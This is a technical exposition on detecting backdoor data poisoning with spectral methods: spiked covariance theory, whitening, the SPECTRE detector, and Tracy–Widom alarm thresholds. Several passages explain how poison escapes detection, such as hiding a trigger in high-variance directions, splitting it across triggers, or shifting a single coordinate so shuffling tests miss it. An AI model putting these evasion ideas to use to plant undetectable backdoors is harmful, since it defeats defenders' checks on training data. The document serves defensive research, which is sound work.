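Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, replace the equal variances with an arbitrary distribution H and add a few spikes outside it. In a poisoned class, H describes the clean variances, and the spike is the population eigenvalue α that the poison creates. (The letter α no longer stands for the strength of a trigger.) If Δ lies along an eigenvector of the clean covariance with variance t₀, then α = t₀ + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If Δ lies across several eigenvectors, α solves

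ε(1 − ε)Δᵀ(αI − Σ_clean)⁻¹Δ = 1.

The position of the sample eigenvalue depends on the function

ψ(α) = α + γα ∫ t/(α − t) dH(t),

where the integral is the average of t/(α − t) over the clean variances t. If ψ′(α) > 0, the sample eigenvalue settles at ψ(α), outside the bulk. If not, it ends up inside the bulk or at one of its edges. The derivative is

ψ′(α) = 1 − γ ∫ t²/(α − t)² dH(t),

so a spike separates when the average of t²/(α − t)² is less than 1/γ. Every clean direction contributes to this average, and those with variances close to α contribute most. When all the clean variances equal σ², the condition becomes ℓ > √γ, the BBP threshold.

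The bulk can now consist of several intervals, so an eigenvalue can separate from it by falling in a gap between them. Bai and Yao prove that a separated sample eigenvalue keeps the rank of its population eigenvalue. In their example, γ is 0.3 and the 600 base eigenvalues are split equally among 1, 4 and 10. The bulk fills the intervals from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18.0. Two spikes at 2 produce sample eigenvalues near 1.55, in the gap. These rank 406th and 407th out of 609, so a detector that computes only the top eigenvector would miss them.

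A spike can also exceed every clean variance and still fail to separate. In the same example, the largest base eigenvalue is 10, but a spike must exceed 13.19 to separate. A spike of 12 would leave the top sample eigenvalue at the edge, 18.0.

The model is useful beyond this problem because it doesn't require the ordinary eigenvalues to be equal. For that reason, *Estimation of the number of spikes using a generalized spike population model* (2018) uses it to count spikes in gene-expression data.

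### A poisoned group hidden by clean variance

Suppose a class has 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, and the clean variance is 1 in half of the directions and 4 in the other half. The attacker poisons 250 examples, whose mean lies 6 units from the clean mean along a direction with clean variance 1. The poison adds 0.0475 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance in that direction, so α = 2.71.

With γ = 0.8192, ψ′ is negative everywhere between 1 and 4, so the bulk is a single interval and the poison leaves no isolated eigenvalue. The top sample eigenvalue stays at 11.24, the same as in a clean class. The poison would move it only if α exceeded 6.58, which requires a distance of 10.8 between the means. At a distance of 10, the poisoned direction would have a true variance of 5.75, more than any clean direction, but the top sample eigenvalue would still be 11.24.

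In the averaged representation, by contrast, which has 64 dimensions, the bulk splits in two for the same variances and shift, with an empty interval from 1.16 to 3.39. The poison's eigenvalue, at about 2.67, is the only one in that interval, so a defender who plotted all 64 eigenvalues could see it. But it ranks 33rd, behind the 32 eigenvalues from the directions with variance 4, so the top eigenvector is unrelated to the poison.

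Looking for isolated eigenvalues lower in the spectrum would work in this artificial case, but probably not on real data. Finotello and colleagues found that real data tend to have a near-continuous bulk, which leaves few gaps where an isolated eigenvalue could appear.

### Whitening with the true clean covariance

Whitening gives the clean examples equal variance in every direction. It replaces each representation x with

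Σ_clean^(−1/2)(x − μ_clean).

The clean covariance becomes the identity matrix, and the difference between the means becomes Σ_clean^(−1/2)Δ, whose squared length is ΔᵀΣ_clean⁻¹Δ. Statisticians call this the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures the shift along each clean eigenvector in standard deviations of the clean data along that eigenvector. If the poisoned examples have the same covariance as the clean ones, the mixture identity gives a single spike of strength

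ℓ = ε(1 − ε)ΔᵀΣ_clean⁻¹Δ.

All the results for equal variances then apply, with ΔᵀΣ_clean⁻¹Δ in place of ‖Δ‖²/σ².

After whitening, the poisoned mean in the example with 4,096 dimensions lies 6 standard deviations from the clean one, so ℓ = 1.71, well above the threshold of 0.905. The top eigenvalue is 4.01, above the edge of 3.63. Deleting the 7.5% of examples with the highest outlier scores removes about 96% of the 250 poisoned examples. Before whitening, deleting the same share would have removed about 19 of them, no more than random deletion.

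Whitening also improves the projection direction. Without whitening, the top eigenvector at best points along Δ. After whitening, projecting on the ideal eigenvector gives ΔᵀΣ_clean⁻¹x, which is Fisher's linear discriminant, the best linear score for separating two Gaussian groups that share a covariance. The discriminant gives less weight to coordinates where clean examples vary a lot, even if the poison shifts those coordinates too.

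Whitening also makes harmless groups within the class less of a problem. If some of the birds appear over water, the difference between them and the other birds is part of Σ_clean, so whitening reduces the variance along that direction to 1.

### The cost of estimating the clean covariance

A defender doesn't know Σ_clean, but one who has m examples known to be clean can whiten with their sample covariance instead. This estimate has random errors. In a direction where the m examples happen to vary less than Σ_clean implies, whitening stretches the data too much, which creates a large eigenvalue even without poison.

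Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, calculate the damage. Their motivation was radar, sonar and similar problems, in which engineers can often record the noise alone before looking for a signal. They assume Gaussian data and m larger than p, because otherwise the estimated covariance has no inverse. With γ₂ = p/m, their threshold simplifies to

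ℓ > (γ₂ + r)/(1 − γ₂), where r = √(γ + γ₂ − γγ₂).

As m grows, γ₂ goes to zero and the threshold returns to √γ. The edge of the whitened spectrum is (1 + threshold)², as with a known covariance. The table lists the threshold and the edge for a class of 5,000 examples, along with the distance, in clean standard deviations, at which a 5% poisoned group becomes visible.

| Dimension p | Clean examples m | Threshold for ℓ | Edge | Distance needed |
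|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | covariance known | 0.11 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 5,000 | 0.17 | 1.38 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 1.86 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.57 | 2.48 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 100 | 4.01 | 25.1 | 9.2 |
| 4,096 | covariance known | 0.91 | 3.63 | 4.4 |
| 4,096 | 50,000 | 1.08 | 4.34 | 4.8 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 9.97 | 120 | 14.5 |

With 500 clean examples in 64 dimensions, the threshold is about five times as high as with a known covariance. That may be acceptable, because the groups have to be 3 or 4 standard deviations apart anyway for the examples to be sorted well. In 4,096 dimensions, even 5,000 clean examples are far too few. Few defenders could verify 50,000 examples of a single class, and those who could might not need the suspicious data.

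A larger suspicious class doesn't make up for a small clean sample. With 500 clean examples in 64 dimensions, even an unlimited number of suspicious examples with the same poisoned share would lower the threshold only from 0.57 to 0.56. Reducing the dimension helps much more because it lowers both ratios of dimension to sample size, but it may discard the direction that contains the poison.

The clean examples must also closely resemble the clean part of the class. If the network trained on the suspicious class but not on the m clean examples, the two sets may differ in variance for that reason alone. In the regression described earlier, whitening with fresh data could shrink the spike to a quarter of its strength.

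### Why a class cannot whiten itself

Without verified examples, a defender might try to whiten the class with its own covariance S. But the covariance of the result is

S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) = I,

so every eigenvalue equals 1 and no direction stands out, however strong the poison was.

Whitening is an invertible change of coordinates, so the poisoned and clean groups are still as far apart, relative to the noise, as before. But the excess variance that would have let PCA detect the poisoned examples is gone. After whitening with the contaminated population covariance, the distance between the groups contributes ℓ/(1 + ℓ) to the variance along the poisoned direction and the noise contributes 1/(1 + ℓ), so the total is always 1.

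Scoring the whitened examples by length instead of by projection doesn't solve this. The poison inflates the covariance used for whitening, so the shift can add at most (1 − ε)/ε to a poisoned example's squared length, however far the attacker moves the group. This limit is 19 when 5% of the class is poisoned. In 64 dimensions, the squared length of an ordinary Gaussian example averages 64 with a standard deviation of 11, so many poisoned examples would pass as ordinary.

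The defender therefore needs the covariance of the clean examples but can only estimate it from a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Robust statistics provides estimators that stay accurate when an adversary has corrupted a small fraction of the data.

### How SPECTRE works

Hayase and colleagues built such an estimator into a detector called SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation). It follows the outline of Tran and colleagues' detector, including the quota of deletions and the final retraining, but chooses the examples to delete in a new way.

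1. Project the centred representations on their top k eigenvectors.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance in those k dimensions with a robust estimator.
3. Whiten all the examples, clean and poisoned, with these estimates.
4. Give each example a quantum-entropy (QUE) score, and delete the examples with the highest scores.

The projection is necessary because the guarantee for the robust covariance estimator requires on the order of k²/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With all 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is nearly 7 billion examples. With 20 dimensions it is still 160,000, so a class of 5,000 images is far too small for the guarantee to apply even after the projection.

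No single value of k works for every attack. Detecting one attack with 31 poisoned images required k to be at least 85, probably because the poison's eigenvalue ranked low, as in the 64-dimensional example, where it ranked 33rd. For another attack, with 500 poisoned images, the detector worked up to about k = 55 and failed completely at k = 60. Hayase and colleagues attribute failures at large k to the clean data's heavy tails in the lower-ranked directions, which make the robust estimator inaccurate.

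They solve this by trying many values of k. For each one, they run the detector, whiten the whole class again with the covariance of the remaining examples, and compute the average QUE score. A high average suggests that the deletion removed the poison from the covariance estimate, since the poisoned examples then stand out, so they choose the k with the highest average. Across their attacks, this rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and never less than 87.1%. Fixing k at 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

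The QUE score is a compromise between an example's length and its projection on the top eigenvector. Let h be a whitened example and C the covariance of all the whitened examples, with largest eigenvalue λ₁. The score is

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp[η(C − I)/(λ₁ − 1)].

Here exp is the matrix exponential, so a direction with eigenvalue λ gets the weight exp[η(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)]. At η = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the average squared coordinate. As η grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top eigenvector. Hayase and colleagues use η = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. If all the other eigenvalues are close to 1, the top direction has about 74% of the total weight when k = 20 and 36% when k = 100.

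They compared settings on three attacks, and the table shows how many poisoned images each one left in the class.

| Attack | Length only (η = 0) | η = 4 | Top eigenvector only (η = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The top eigenvector left 118 images in the strongest attack, even though a large spike should be easy to use. It was 35.7° away from the line between the means. An angle of 52° did little harm in the equal-variance model, but there the poisoned group had the same covariance as the clean one. In this attack, the whitened poisoned examples varied widely in many directions. That spread enters the mixture identity through the term εΣ_poison and can pull the top eigenvector away from Δ. It also makes poisoned examples longer, which is why length worked well. In the weak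 three-pixel attack, only one direction was useful, and length mixed it with many others.

### What SPECTRE removed

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images of deer and up to 500 poisoned images labelled as deer. In the attacks with several triggers, each poisoned training image carried only one trigger, but the attacker used them all together at test time. The periodic attacks added a faint repeating pattern to the whole image. The clean-label attack in the table made real deer hard to recognise by blending them with other images in the latent space of an image generator, then added small patches to the corners as a trigger.

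| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by Tran and colleagues' detector | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 122 |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 495 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 0 | 241 |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 493 |
| One periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 123 |
| Clean-label, generated images | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 125 |

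When models were retrained on the data SPECTRE left, the pixel and periodic attacks in the table succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Of 500 marked trucks labelled as deer, Tran and colleagues' detector removed 471 when the trigger was a single pixel, but only 19 when it was a periodic pattern. The visibility of poisoned images therefore depends on the direction in which the trigger moves them as well as on their number.

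SPECTRE sometimes removed nothing when the attacker planted only 15 or 31 images, but many of those attacks hardly worked. With 31 images and one periodic pattern, the attack worked 31.8% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 28 of the 31 images.

Hayase and colleagues also tested what whitening contributes. They kept the projection and the QUE score, and either skipped whitening, whitened with the contaminated sample covariance, or whitened with the robust estimate. These are the numbers of poisoned images removed. (The counts for the full method differ slightly from those in the main experiments.)

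| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Contaminated covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Clean-label, generated images | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Whitening with the robust estimate worked best throughout, though whitening with the contaminated covariance worked better than the algebra might suggest. When every eigenvalue is 1, the QUE score weights all directions equally, so it probably acted like a measure of length. Poisoned images that vary more widely than clean ones would still score somewhat higher. Relying on this would be risky, because it would not catch an attack whose poisoned images cluster tightly.

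Hayase and colleagues identify the poisoned class as the one with the highest average QUE score. This was correct for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. But the rule picks a class even when all of them are clean, so a defender can't use it to tell whether an attack has taken place.

SPECTRE also needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples for the robust estimator and the quota. In three attacks, changing the quota made little difference once it exceeded the true number. A robust estimator may also mistake a small harmless group for contamination. If 5% of the bird photographs were taken over water and the estimator treated them as corrupted, whitening would exaggerate their difference from the rest, and SPECTRE could delete them instead of the poison.

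The results were less consistent for nine other pairs of classes. SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison in every single-pixel attack, but when 125 poisoned images were divided among three pixels, it removed fewer than half of them for five of the nine pairs. It removed none of the 125 marked deer labelled as automobiles, and the attack still succeeded 34.6% of the time after retraining. It removed one of the 125 marked dogs labelled as cats, and the attack's success rate rose from 53.3% before the defence to 66.8% after it.

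Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined. Dividing the poison among three triggers also weakens each spike. The original pair, trucks labeled as deer, was therefore relatively easy to defend, and the near-complete removal of poison for that pair doesn't carry over to every weak attack.

### When robust whitening provably works

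The guarantee for the robust estimator covers only the covariance, not the detection of poison. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) provides a theorem about detection. The paper studies federated learning, in which many participants (called clients) train a shared model without handing over their data, but the theorem also applies to an ordinary training set.

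They assume that the clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian, and that after whitening the poisoned group has variance at most ξ in every direction, with ξ < 1. The poisoned group must therefore vary less than the clean one everywhere. The theorem then requires a separation of

√(ΔᵀΣ_clean⁻¹Δ) ≥ C√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

where C is an unspecified constant. With a sample of the order of p²/ε³ or more, and ε small enough, filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to a multiple of ε³, or of any higher power if C is larger. The conclusion holds with probability at least 9/10.

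The proof starts from the robust covariance estimate, whose error is of order ε log(1/ε). After whitening, the covariance of the whole class is therefore close to

(1 − ε)I + ε × (whitened poison covariance) + ε(1 − ε) × (the rank-one term from Δ).

The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds how far a perturbation can rotate an eigenvector by the perturbation's size relative to the signal. Here the signal is about ε times the squared distance between the means, and the perturbation is about ε(log(1/ε) + ξ). The factor ε cancels in the ratio, so a smaller poisoned share makes the eigenvector only slightly harder to estimate. Once the eigenvector is accurate enough, the quota places the cut-off √log(1/ε) clean standard deviations from the mean, up to a constant factor. The poisoned group is tightly clustered well beyond the cut-off, so few of its members fall inside it.

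This is a much weaker requirement on the distance than the one in Tran and colleagues' lemma. At ε = 0.05, log(1/ε) is 3.0, while the lemma's 1/ε is 20, though the unknown constant prevents a direct comparison. Part of the improvement comes from assuming Gaussian data.

The required distance doesn't depend on the dimension because the sample-size condition makes γ tiny. With n at least p²/ε³, the BBP threshold for the squared distance is at most about √(ε/p), which any useful separation exceeds. For SPECTRE's 20 dimensions and 5% poison, the condition would require about 3.2 million examples, ignoring constant factors. The theorem explains why robust whitening can work, but it doesn't show that 5,000 images are enough.

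It also covers only the score based on the top eigenvector, not the QUE score with η = 4 that SPECTRE uses. In the one-pixel attack where scoring with the top eigenvector left 118 of 500 images, the poisoned examples varied more than the clean ones in many directions, which violates the condition ξ < 1. The theorem doesn't explain why the QUE score worked there.

Wang and colleagues construct an example to argue that both whitening and robustness are necessary. All the poisoned examples sit at one point, displaced along a direction in which clean data barely vary, while clean variance in every other direction is large. Without whitening, the top eigenvector is almost perpendicular to the displacement. The poisoned examples project close to the middle, so the filter deletes only clean examples and the poisoned share rises. Whitening with the contaminated covariance gives every direction the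 same variance, so the top eigenvector is arbitrary, and in high dimensions an arbitrary direction is also nearly perpendicular to the displacement. The example shows that, with this score, neither skipping whitening nor using the contaminated covariance is guaranteed to work in general, though experiments show that using the contaminated covariance can still catch some poison in practice.

A filter that misses a little poison may also fail when training continues indefinitely. In federated experiments on handwritten digits with 15% of the clients malicious, Wang and colleagues applied SPECTRE to averaged representations in every round. After prolonged training, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, because a few malicious updates passed the filter in each round and their effects accumulated. They reduced the success rate to 0.7% by training a second model on filtered updates, stopping it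 early, and using it to check any input that the main model assigned to the target class.

### A shift along a direction of large clean variance

Whitening makes poison easier to detect if it shifts examples in directions where clean examples vary little, and harder to detect if they vary a lot there. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose the poisoned mean is 8 from the clean mean, along a direction of variance 4. Before whitening, the population eigenvalue is 7.04, above the 6.58 needed, and the top sample eigenvalue is slightly past the edge. After whitening, the distance is 4 standard deviations and ℓ is 0.76, below the threshold of 0.905, so the poison no longer produces a sample eigenvalue past the edge.

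This happens because whitening raises the noise in the low-variance directions to the same level as in all other directions. Before whitening, the noise in those directions has little effect on the top eigenvector. A defender could cover both cases by running the detector with and without whitening, but this would delete more clean data.

Neither version works if the shift is smaller. At a distance of 4 along the same direction, the means are only 2 standard deviations apart. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, a cut halfway between the means misclassifies 16% of each group, and no other linear score does better. More data or a better covariance estimate would help the defender find the direction, but the groups would still overlap along it.

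An attacker might therefore look for a trigger that the network represents like ordinary variation within the target class. Hayase and colleagues divided the poison among several triggers but did not aim their attacks at high-variance directions. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, a trigger in such a direction also gets less weight, which weakens the backdoor. The backdoor may not weaken in the same way in a deep network, because the attacker chooses the trigger in the image and training determines its direction in the representation.

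## Setting the alarm level with the Tracy–Widom law

SPECTRE treats the class with the highest average score as poisoned, so it flags a class even when all of them are clean. To tell whether an attack has happened, a defender needs a cut-off on the top eigenvalue that clean classes rarely exceed. A separate cut-off on the outlier scores determines which examples to delete. The Tracy–Widom law gives the eigenvalue cut-off, provided the clean data behave like the noise it describes.

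### The largest eigenvalue of pure noise

Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, worked out how far the top eigenvalue of pure noise strays from the edge of the bulk. For n examples with p independent Gaussian coordinates of variance σ², define

centre = (√(n − 1) + √p)²,

scale = (√(n − 1) + √p) × (1/√(n − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3).

If λ̂₁ is the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance S, the quantity (nλ̂₁/σ² − centre)/scale approaches the Tracy–Widom law as n and p grow in proportion. Its distribution function is

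F₁(t) = exp{−½ ∫ [q(x) + (x − t)q(x)²] dx}, with x running from t to infinity,

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and approaches the Airy function for large x. In practice, one looks up the values. The law has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27, with 95% of its probability below 0.98 and 99% below 2.02.

For p = 64, n = 5,000 and σ² = 1, dividing Johnstone's centre and scale by n gives 1.2389 and 0.0082. The edge of the bulk is 1.239, and the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is

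1.2389 + 0.98 × 0.0082 ≈ 1.247.

For a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm level is 1.255. The Tracy–Widom law has a negative mean, so the top eigenvalue of a clean class averages 1.229, which is below the bulk edge. Even so, an alarm set at the edge would flag about one clean class in six.

The fluctuations are this small because the density of eigenvalues near the edge of the bulk falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. The number of eigenvalues within a distance t of the edge therefore grows like p × t^(3/2). The top eigenvalue sits roughly where this number reaches 1, at a distance of order p^(−2/3).

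Johnstone's simulations with 10,000 samples show that the approximation works even for small matrices. With only five examples and five dimensions, 94.8% of the top eigenvalues fell below the nominal 95% point. The approximation is less accurate when examples far outnumber dimensions. Ma improved it in *Accuracy of the Tracy–Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (2012) by replacing n − 1 and p in the formulas with n − ½ and p − ½. For 1,000 examples in 10 dimensions, 96.3% of the top eigenvalues fell below the nominal 95% point with Johnstone's constants and 95.2% with Ma's. In the example with 64 dimensions, Ma's constants lower the cut-off only from 1.247 to 1.246.

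### Testing ten classes or a thousand

A defender who tests ten clean classes at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A thousand clean classes would produce about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of classes. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less even when the tests are dependent. They are dependent here because one network computes all the representations.

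This correction raises the cut-off only slightly, even when the permitted error rate falls a thousandfold, because the right tail of the Tracy–Widom law shrinks roughly like exp(−⅔t^(3/2)). The table gives cut-offs for classes of 5,000 examples with σ² = 1. The quantiles for 10 and 1,000 classes come from the law's tail formula. At the distances listed, the test has roughly even odds of detecting a poisoned group that makes up 5% of the class.

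| Classes tested | False-alarm rate per class | Quantile | Cut-off, p = 64 | Distance, p = 64 | Cut-off, p = 4,096 | Distance, p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.98 | 1.247 | 1.8σ | 3.637 | 4.6σ |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.42 | 1.259 | 1.9σ | 3.649 | 4.7σ |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.67 | 1.277 | 2.1σ | 3.668 | 4.8σ |

The last row needs some caution because Johnstone and Ma checked the approximation up to the 99% point. A rate of 0.005% lies far beyond that, where small departures from the assumptions matter most.

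### How often the test finds a real group

When the spike is well above the BBP threshold, the top eigenvalue fluctuates around its limit (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) with an approximately Gaussian distribution. Its standard deviation, again in units of σ², is

√(2/n) × (1 + ℓ) × √(1 − γ/ℓ²).

(Baik and colleagues proved the version for complex data, which has 1/n in place of 2/n. Paul proved the real one.)

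In the earlier example with 64 dimensions, 250 poisoned examples among 5,000 and means 2σ apart, the top eigenvalue centres on 1.270 with a standard deviation of 0.019. A test of this class alone detects the poison about 89% of the time. The detection rate drops to 73% with the cut-off for ten classes and 36% with the cut-off for a thousand. If the means were 2.5σ apart, the test would almost never miss the poison, even with the cut-off for a thousand classes.

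The Gaussian formula fails close to the threshold, where its standard deviation shrinks to zero. For complex Gaussian data, Baik and colleagues showed that the distribution function exactly at the threshold is the square of F₁. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a spike at the threshold almost 40% of the time. Baik and colleagues also found a family of intermediate laws for spikes very close to the threshold, so in a finite sample the chance of detection rises smoothly as the spike crosses it.

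### What breaks the calibration

All these error rates assume that clean representations are Gaussian noise of known, equal variance. The cut-off lies so close to the edge that small departures from these assumptions can make it unreliable.

A defender has to estimate σ². Ma suggests using the average of the eigenvalues of S, which under the noise model has a typical error of only 0.25% for p = 64 and n = 5,000. But the edge is proportional to σ², so an estimate 1% too low would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 29%, or to about 96% with 4,096 dimensions. The poison also inflates the average slightly, which reduces the chance of detection from 89% to 85% in the 2σ example. Leaving out obviously oversized eigenvalues before averaging avoids most of this loss.

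Unequal clean variances cause far larger errors in the cut-off. El Karoui proved in 2007 that the largest eigenvalue of complex Gaussian data can still follow a Tracy–Widom law when the variances differ, if the largest variances aren't isolated from the rest. Later universality theorems extended this to real data and to non-Gaussian data with light enough tails. The law's centre and scale then depend on the whole distribution of clean variances. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, half with variance 1 and half with variance 4, the correct 5% cut-off is about 11.27. A defender who assumed that every direction had the average variance, 2.5, would set it at 9.09. The top eigenvalue of a clean class is about 11.2, so every clean class would fail the test.

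Heavy tails matter because a single unusual example can act as a spike. In a class of 5,000 examples with 64 dimensions, one clean image whose representation was about 3.5 times as long as normal would set off the alarm about half the time. With 4,096 dimensions, 1.5 times the normal length would be enough. Inspecting the outlier scores would quickly reveal the cause, because one example would account for nearly all of the total.

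The hardest problem is that natural structure in clean data can also set off the alarm. Johnstone applied his test to the 162 speech recordings he had used to motivate the spiked model. Three eigenvalues were obviously large, so he tested the fourth against noise in the remaining dimensions. It was 3,447, well above the 99% point of 1,768. The test kept rejecting the noise hypothesis down to the twelfth eigenvalue, although nobody had tampered with the recordings, because they naturally varied more in some directions than in others.

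A class of clean photographs is also likely to fail a test for pure noise, because a harmless subgroup, such as birds over water, adds variance just as a poisoned group does. More data makes this false alarm more likely, because the BBP threshold falls as the class grows while the subgroup's share stays the same. With enough photographs, the test will reject almost any real class.

Other spectral detectors also raise false alarms on clean data, more often on some datasets than on others. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines Tran and colleagues' scores with clustering. The two methods flagged some of the same images in two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, but never did so on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. The paper does not yet explain why.

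### Two tests of the theory on machine-learning matrices

Two lines of work from 2026 apply this theory to the matrices inside machine-learning systems, though neither is about poisoning. One, in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) and Ettori's thesis, uses the Marchenko–Pastur law as a baseline for language-model activations. As the model generates text, Ettori's detector, EigenTrack, computes several statistics of the activations' eigenvalues, including the gaps between them and their divergence from the Marchenko–Pastur curve. A small recurrent network then learns how these statistics change when the model hallucinates or receives unfamiliar inputs.

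EigenTrack can therefore work even if clean activations depart from the baseline, as long as the departures differ between good and bad outputs. A defender against poisoning could train a similar classifier, but would need examples of poisoned classes, and the classifier might miss attacks unlike those examples.

(The thesis also states that a population eigenvalue must exceed the edge, σ²(1 + √γ)², before it produces an outlier. The requirement is really σ²(1 + √γ), which is 1.11σ² instead of 1.24σ² in the 64-dimensional example.)

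The other study, Zhang and Wang's *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), tests the BBP threshold directly. It concerns private learning, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any individual example. Zhang and Wang argue that one can reconstruct a layer's activation covariance without seeing the private data, except for the spikes that the data produce.

They first created artificial data with 4,096 examples in 784 dimensions. A spike added variance s² along one direction to noise with variance 1 − s² in every direction. The spike strength is ℓ = s²/(1 − s²), so the threshold ℓ = √γ corresponds to s = 0.551. At s = 0.5, the top eigenvalue was within 1% of the edge, as the theory predicts. But Zhang and Wang's criterion, which required the eigenvalue to exceed the edge by a margin, didn't flag the spike until s reached about 0.7.

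They attribute the delay to finite size, but most of it probably comes from the margin. By the formulas above, a Tracy–Widom cut-off at the 5% level would flag the spike about half the time at s = 0.58 and about 80% of the time at s = 0.6. The eigenvalue is only 1.3% above the edge at s = 0.6 but 14% above it at s = 0.7, so a margin of a few per cent would explain the result. On ideal data, a defender would lose much sensitivity by using such a margin instead of the Tracy–Widom law.

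Zhang and Wang also computed 15 activation covariances from three layers of networks trained on each of five real image datasets. In every one, even the second-largest eigenvalue was between 5.3 and 73 times the edge that the noise model implied, whereas on the artificial data it had matched the edge to within about 1%. They conclude that the threshold "has no calibrated null on real factors", where a factor is one of these covariance matrices.

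This is strong evidence against using the Tracy–Widom cut-off on raw activations. It may overstate the problem somewhat, because these matrices combine all the classes and so include differences between classes, which a within-class covariance would exclude. But the excess here is 5 to 73 times, while only 0.6% separates the edge from the cut-off in the 64-dimensional example, so a single class would have to be far closer to pure noise for the test to work.

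### Shuffling the coordinates

A defender can create noise from the data instead of relying on a formula. The defender independently shuffles each coordinate of the representations among the examples, which preserves the distribution of each coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. The defender then computes the top eigenvalue, and repeats the procedure many times to see what range of values to expect from independent coordinates. This is a form of parallel analysis, which statisticians use to decide how many principal components to keep.

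*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) applies a similar test to a network's weight matrices. It shuffles their entries to get a noise baseline, and treats an eigenvalue as structural only if it exceeds the edge by more than Tracy–Widom fluctuations would explain.

Shuffling removes the need to know σ² and allows for coordinates with different variances or heavy tails. But clean activations are naturally correlated, and shuffling destroys those correlations too, so a clean class would still usually exceed the cut-off.

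Shuffling can also hide the poison. If the trigger shifts only one coordinate, all the variance the poison adds lies in that coordinate and survives the shuffle. The shuffled data then have about the same top eigenvalue as the original, and the test doesn't detect the poison. A shift spread evenly over many coordinates doesn't have this problem, because after shuffling each coordinate keeps only a small part of the added variance.

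Strict error rates also require many shuffles. A test at the 0.5% level needs at least 199 shuffles per class, which is manageable for ten classes. With 1,000 classes, a test at the 0.005% level needs at least 19,999 per class, or about 20 million eigenvalue computations in total.

### Comparison with other classes or with clean data

A better baseline would contain the natural structure of clean photographs but no poison. The other classes in the training set are the most convenient source. A defender could compute the top eigenvalue of every class, perhaps divide it by that class's average variance, and investigate the class with the largest value.

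With ten classes, however, this can't give a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even if all ten are clean and statistically alike, each has a 10% chance of ranking first. Real classes also differ. In Tran and colleagues' data, the top eigenvalue was 38% larger for the clean birds than for the clean cats. Five hundred marked planes raised the birds' top eigenvalue by 66%, which would stand out from a difference of that size, but not by much. A smaller attack on the cats could easily leave their top eigenvalue below that of the clean birds.

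A set of verified clean examples from the same class gives a more direct comparison. *Multivariate Analysis and Jacobi Ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) considers two independent Gaussian samples with the same covariance and finds the largest ratio of their variances along any direction. After a suitable transformation, this ratio also follows the Tracy–Widom law closely. The covariance cancels in the ratio, so unequal variances and natural correlations do not affect the comparison as long as both samples share them. A follow-up, *Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis* (Johnstone, 2009), recommends the approximation in place of tables or special software, at least for initial screening.

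With 5,000 clean examples, 5,000 suspicious ones and 64 dimensions, the 5% cut-off for the ratio is about 1.39. A group that makes up 5% of the suspicious examples then has a 50% chance of being detected if it is shifted by 2.2 clean standard deviations, compared with 1.8 when the defender knows the covariance exactly. This gap is much larger with few clean examples or many dimensions, as the results on whitening with an estimated covariance showed.

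To avoid the Gaussian assumption, the defender can pool the two sets, randomly split the examples into "clean" and "suspicious" sets of the original sizes, recompute the ratio, and repeat this many times. If the suspicious class is clean and both sets come from the same source, every split is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate is correct whatever the distribution. Unlike shuffling the coordinates, this preserves the natural correlations within each example.

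Both versions can miss poison when the network has trained on the suspicious examples but not on the verified clean ones, because training can shrink the variance of the suspicious class, as it did in the regression model. Adding the clean examples to the training set, with their correct labels, should remove most of the discrepancy because the network would then have trained on both sets.

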